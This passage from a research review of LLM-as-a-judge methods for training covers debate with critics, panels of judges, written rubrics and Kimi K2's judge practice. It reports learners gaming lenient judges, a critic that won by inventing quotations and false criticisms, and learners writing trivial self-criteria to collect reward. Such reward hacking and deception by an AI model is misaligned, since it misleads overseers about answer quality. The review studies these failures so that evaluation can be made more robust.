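$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it equals the correlation $\rho$ that determines how many expert labels a judge can save. The lenient judge in the earlier example, which accepted 48 of 60 right answers and 20 of 40 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.32. If a learner got the judge to accept 28 of the 40 wrong answers, the MCC would fall to 0.11.

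The MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but with one it stayed stable for much longer, as did the learner's accuracy. The learner's accuracy also peaked higher with a critic, at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct ones.

The two-point gain is modest, and the stability may matter more. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

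Debate takes longer to train. The researchers cut the size of the training steps to a quarter to keep the process stable, and only half of each batch trained the learner to solve problems. Without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

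The critic learned to persuade the judge, sometimes with false claims. In the runs with the weakened judge, which could not reason at length, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Adding a rebuttal from the generator in these runs raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which agrees with the finding by Elasky and colleagues.

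This experiment is relevant to critics and judges of equal ability because the learner initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge. Its advantage as a critic may have developed during training. In early trials, critics that did not train with the generator were no better than having no critic. A critic that begins as the judge's equal might therefore become useful if it keeps learning the generator's current mistakes. But this learner had more potential than its judge, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if their potential were equal.

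The result also needs replicating. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false criticisms. The model trained in that experiment already solved most of its problems at the start and had little room to reason, which may explain the difference. Both experiments used mathematics, where false criticisms are easier to refute than in a debate about an essay.

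### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among several judges, so that one judge's mistake can be outvoted by the others. Shared errors limit the benefit. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ with each other, the panel is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The panel was therefore worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6.

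The judges decided how two short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and the ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. On the main collection, the judges individually averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel of nine scored 72.0%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

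The best single judge matched the panel on this collection, at 71.8%, and beat it on two others, by 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. But finding the best judge requires ground truth. Without it, a panel protects against choosing a poor judge, although it is unlikely to beat a good one.

Choosing more varied judges helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that differences in model family, prompt or training seed did not remove their shared errors. A panel may still be useful in training if it includes models unrelated to the learner, because their mistakes should be less correlated with the learner's. Using a panel of copies of the learner averages out random variation in their verdicts but does not remove the errors they share.

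A panel normally needs a verdict from every judge on every answer. *DAFE* (2025) reduces the number of verdicts by asking two judges, both with a reference answer, and consulting a third only if they disagree. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of all three. If the first two agree on 90% of answers, the method needs an average of 2.1 verdicts per answer instead of three. Like the full vote, it can't correct a mistake that the first two judges share.

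### Written criteria

A judge can also apply a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. If people write the rubric, it adds information. A rubric that the judge writes itself adds none, but it may make the judge apply the same standard to every answer.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges contradicted themselves on 650 questions with six answers each. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers, as in training. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. When judges were asked to write criteria first, swapping the order of the two answers produced 16% fewer contradictions. Panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15%.

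A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, even when the shorter answer is better. Across the 13 models in the study, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate on other tests, but that doesn't mean making a particular judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

Self-written criteria are riskier in training, because a learner can write a few trivial ones that any answer meets. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges this risk and also rewards answers that meet a separate, trusted rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the judge only for criteria that require an understanding of language, and a program checks the rest, such as whether an answer contains a specific time. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples, checks that each repair still handles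 the earlier cases, and then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. This catches weaknesses that someone thought to test for, but a learner may find others.

### Practice on tasks with known answers

Training can also improve the judge itself, using tasks where a program or an answer key shows which verdicts were right. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI did this for a model that judges its own work.

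Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 on preference datasets to make it a competent judge. For prompts without checkable answers, K2 then wrote several replies and compared them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria described general values such as clarity. Others banned tricks that might sway a judge, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the reply is good. People wrote further criteria for particular kinds of prompt.

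K2 also trained on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results, and Moonshot used its attempts at these tasks to keep updating the judge. The checks gave the judge a steady supply of new information, namely correct verdicts on K2's current answers. This could address one weakness of a frozen judge, which is that it stays the same while the learner changes. The method requires few extra resources if a developer already trains on checkable tasks.

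Moonshot argues that this practice also improves K2's judgment of creative writing and other subjective work. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. But K2's data, size and other training also affected its answers, so the votes can't show how much the judge's practice contributed.

DeepSeek-V4 also combines checkable tasks with self-judging. DeepSeek reports robust scoring, but it also used human annotations and doesn't separate their effect from that of practice on checkable tasks.

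Some evidence suggests that practice helps a judge within a subject. When Kenton and colleagues trained their critic directly on correct labels, it learned to mark mathematics solutions accurately. But judging skill can vary widely between similar tasks. Hiss and colleagues studied a small learner whose rankings of its own solutions were useful for long sums but misleading for grade-school word problems. Practice on mathematics may also teach a judge to look for a definite error, which many poor essays don't contain.

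The written criteria can introduce biases that practice on mathematics would not reveal. Moonshot warns that K2's rules penalise disclaimers and hedging, so K2 may favour confident replies even when the right answer is uncertain. GPT-4's cautious reply about South Africa's president might score lower under such rules.
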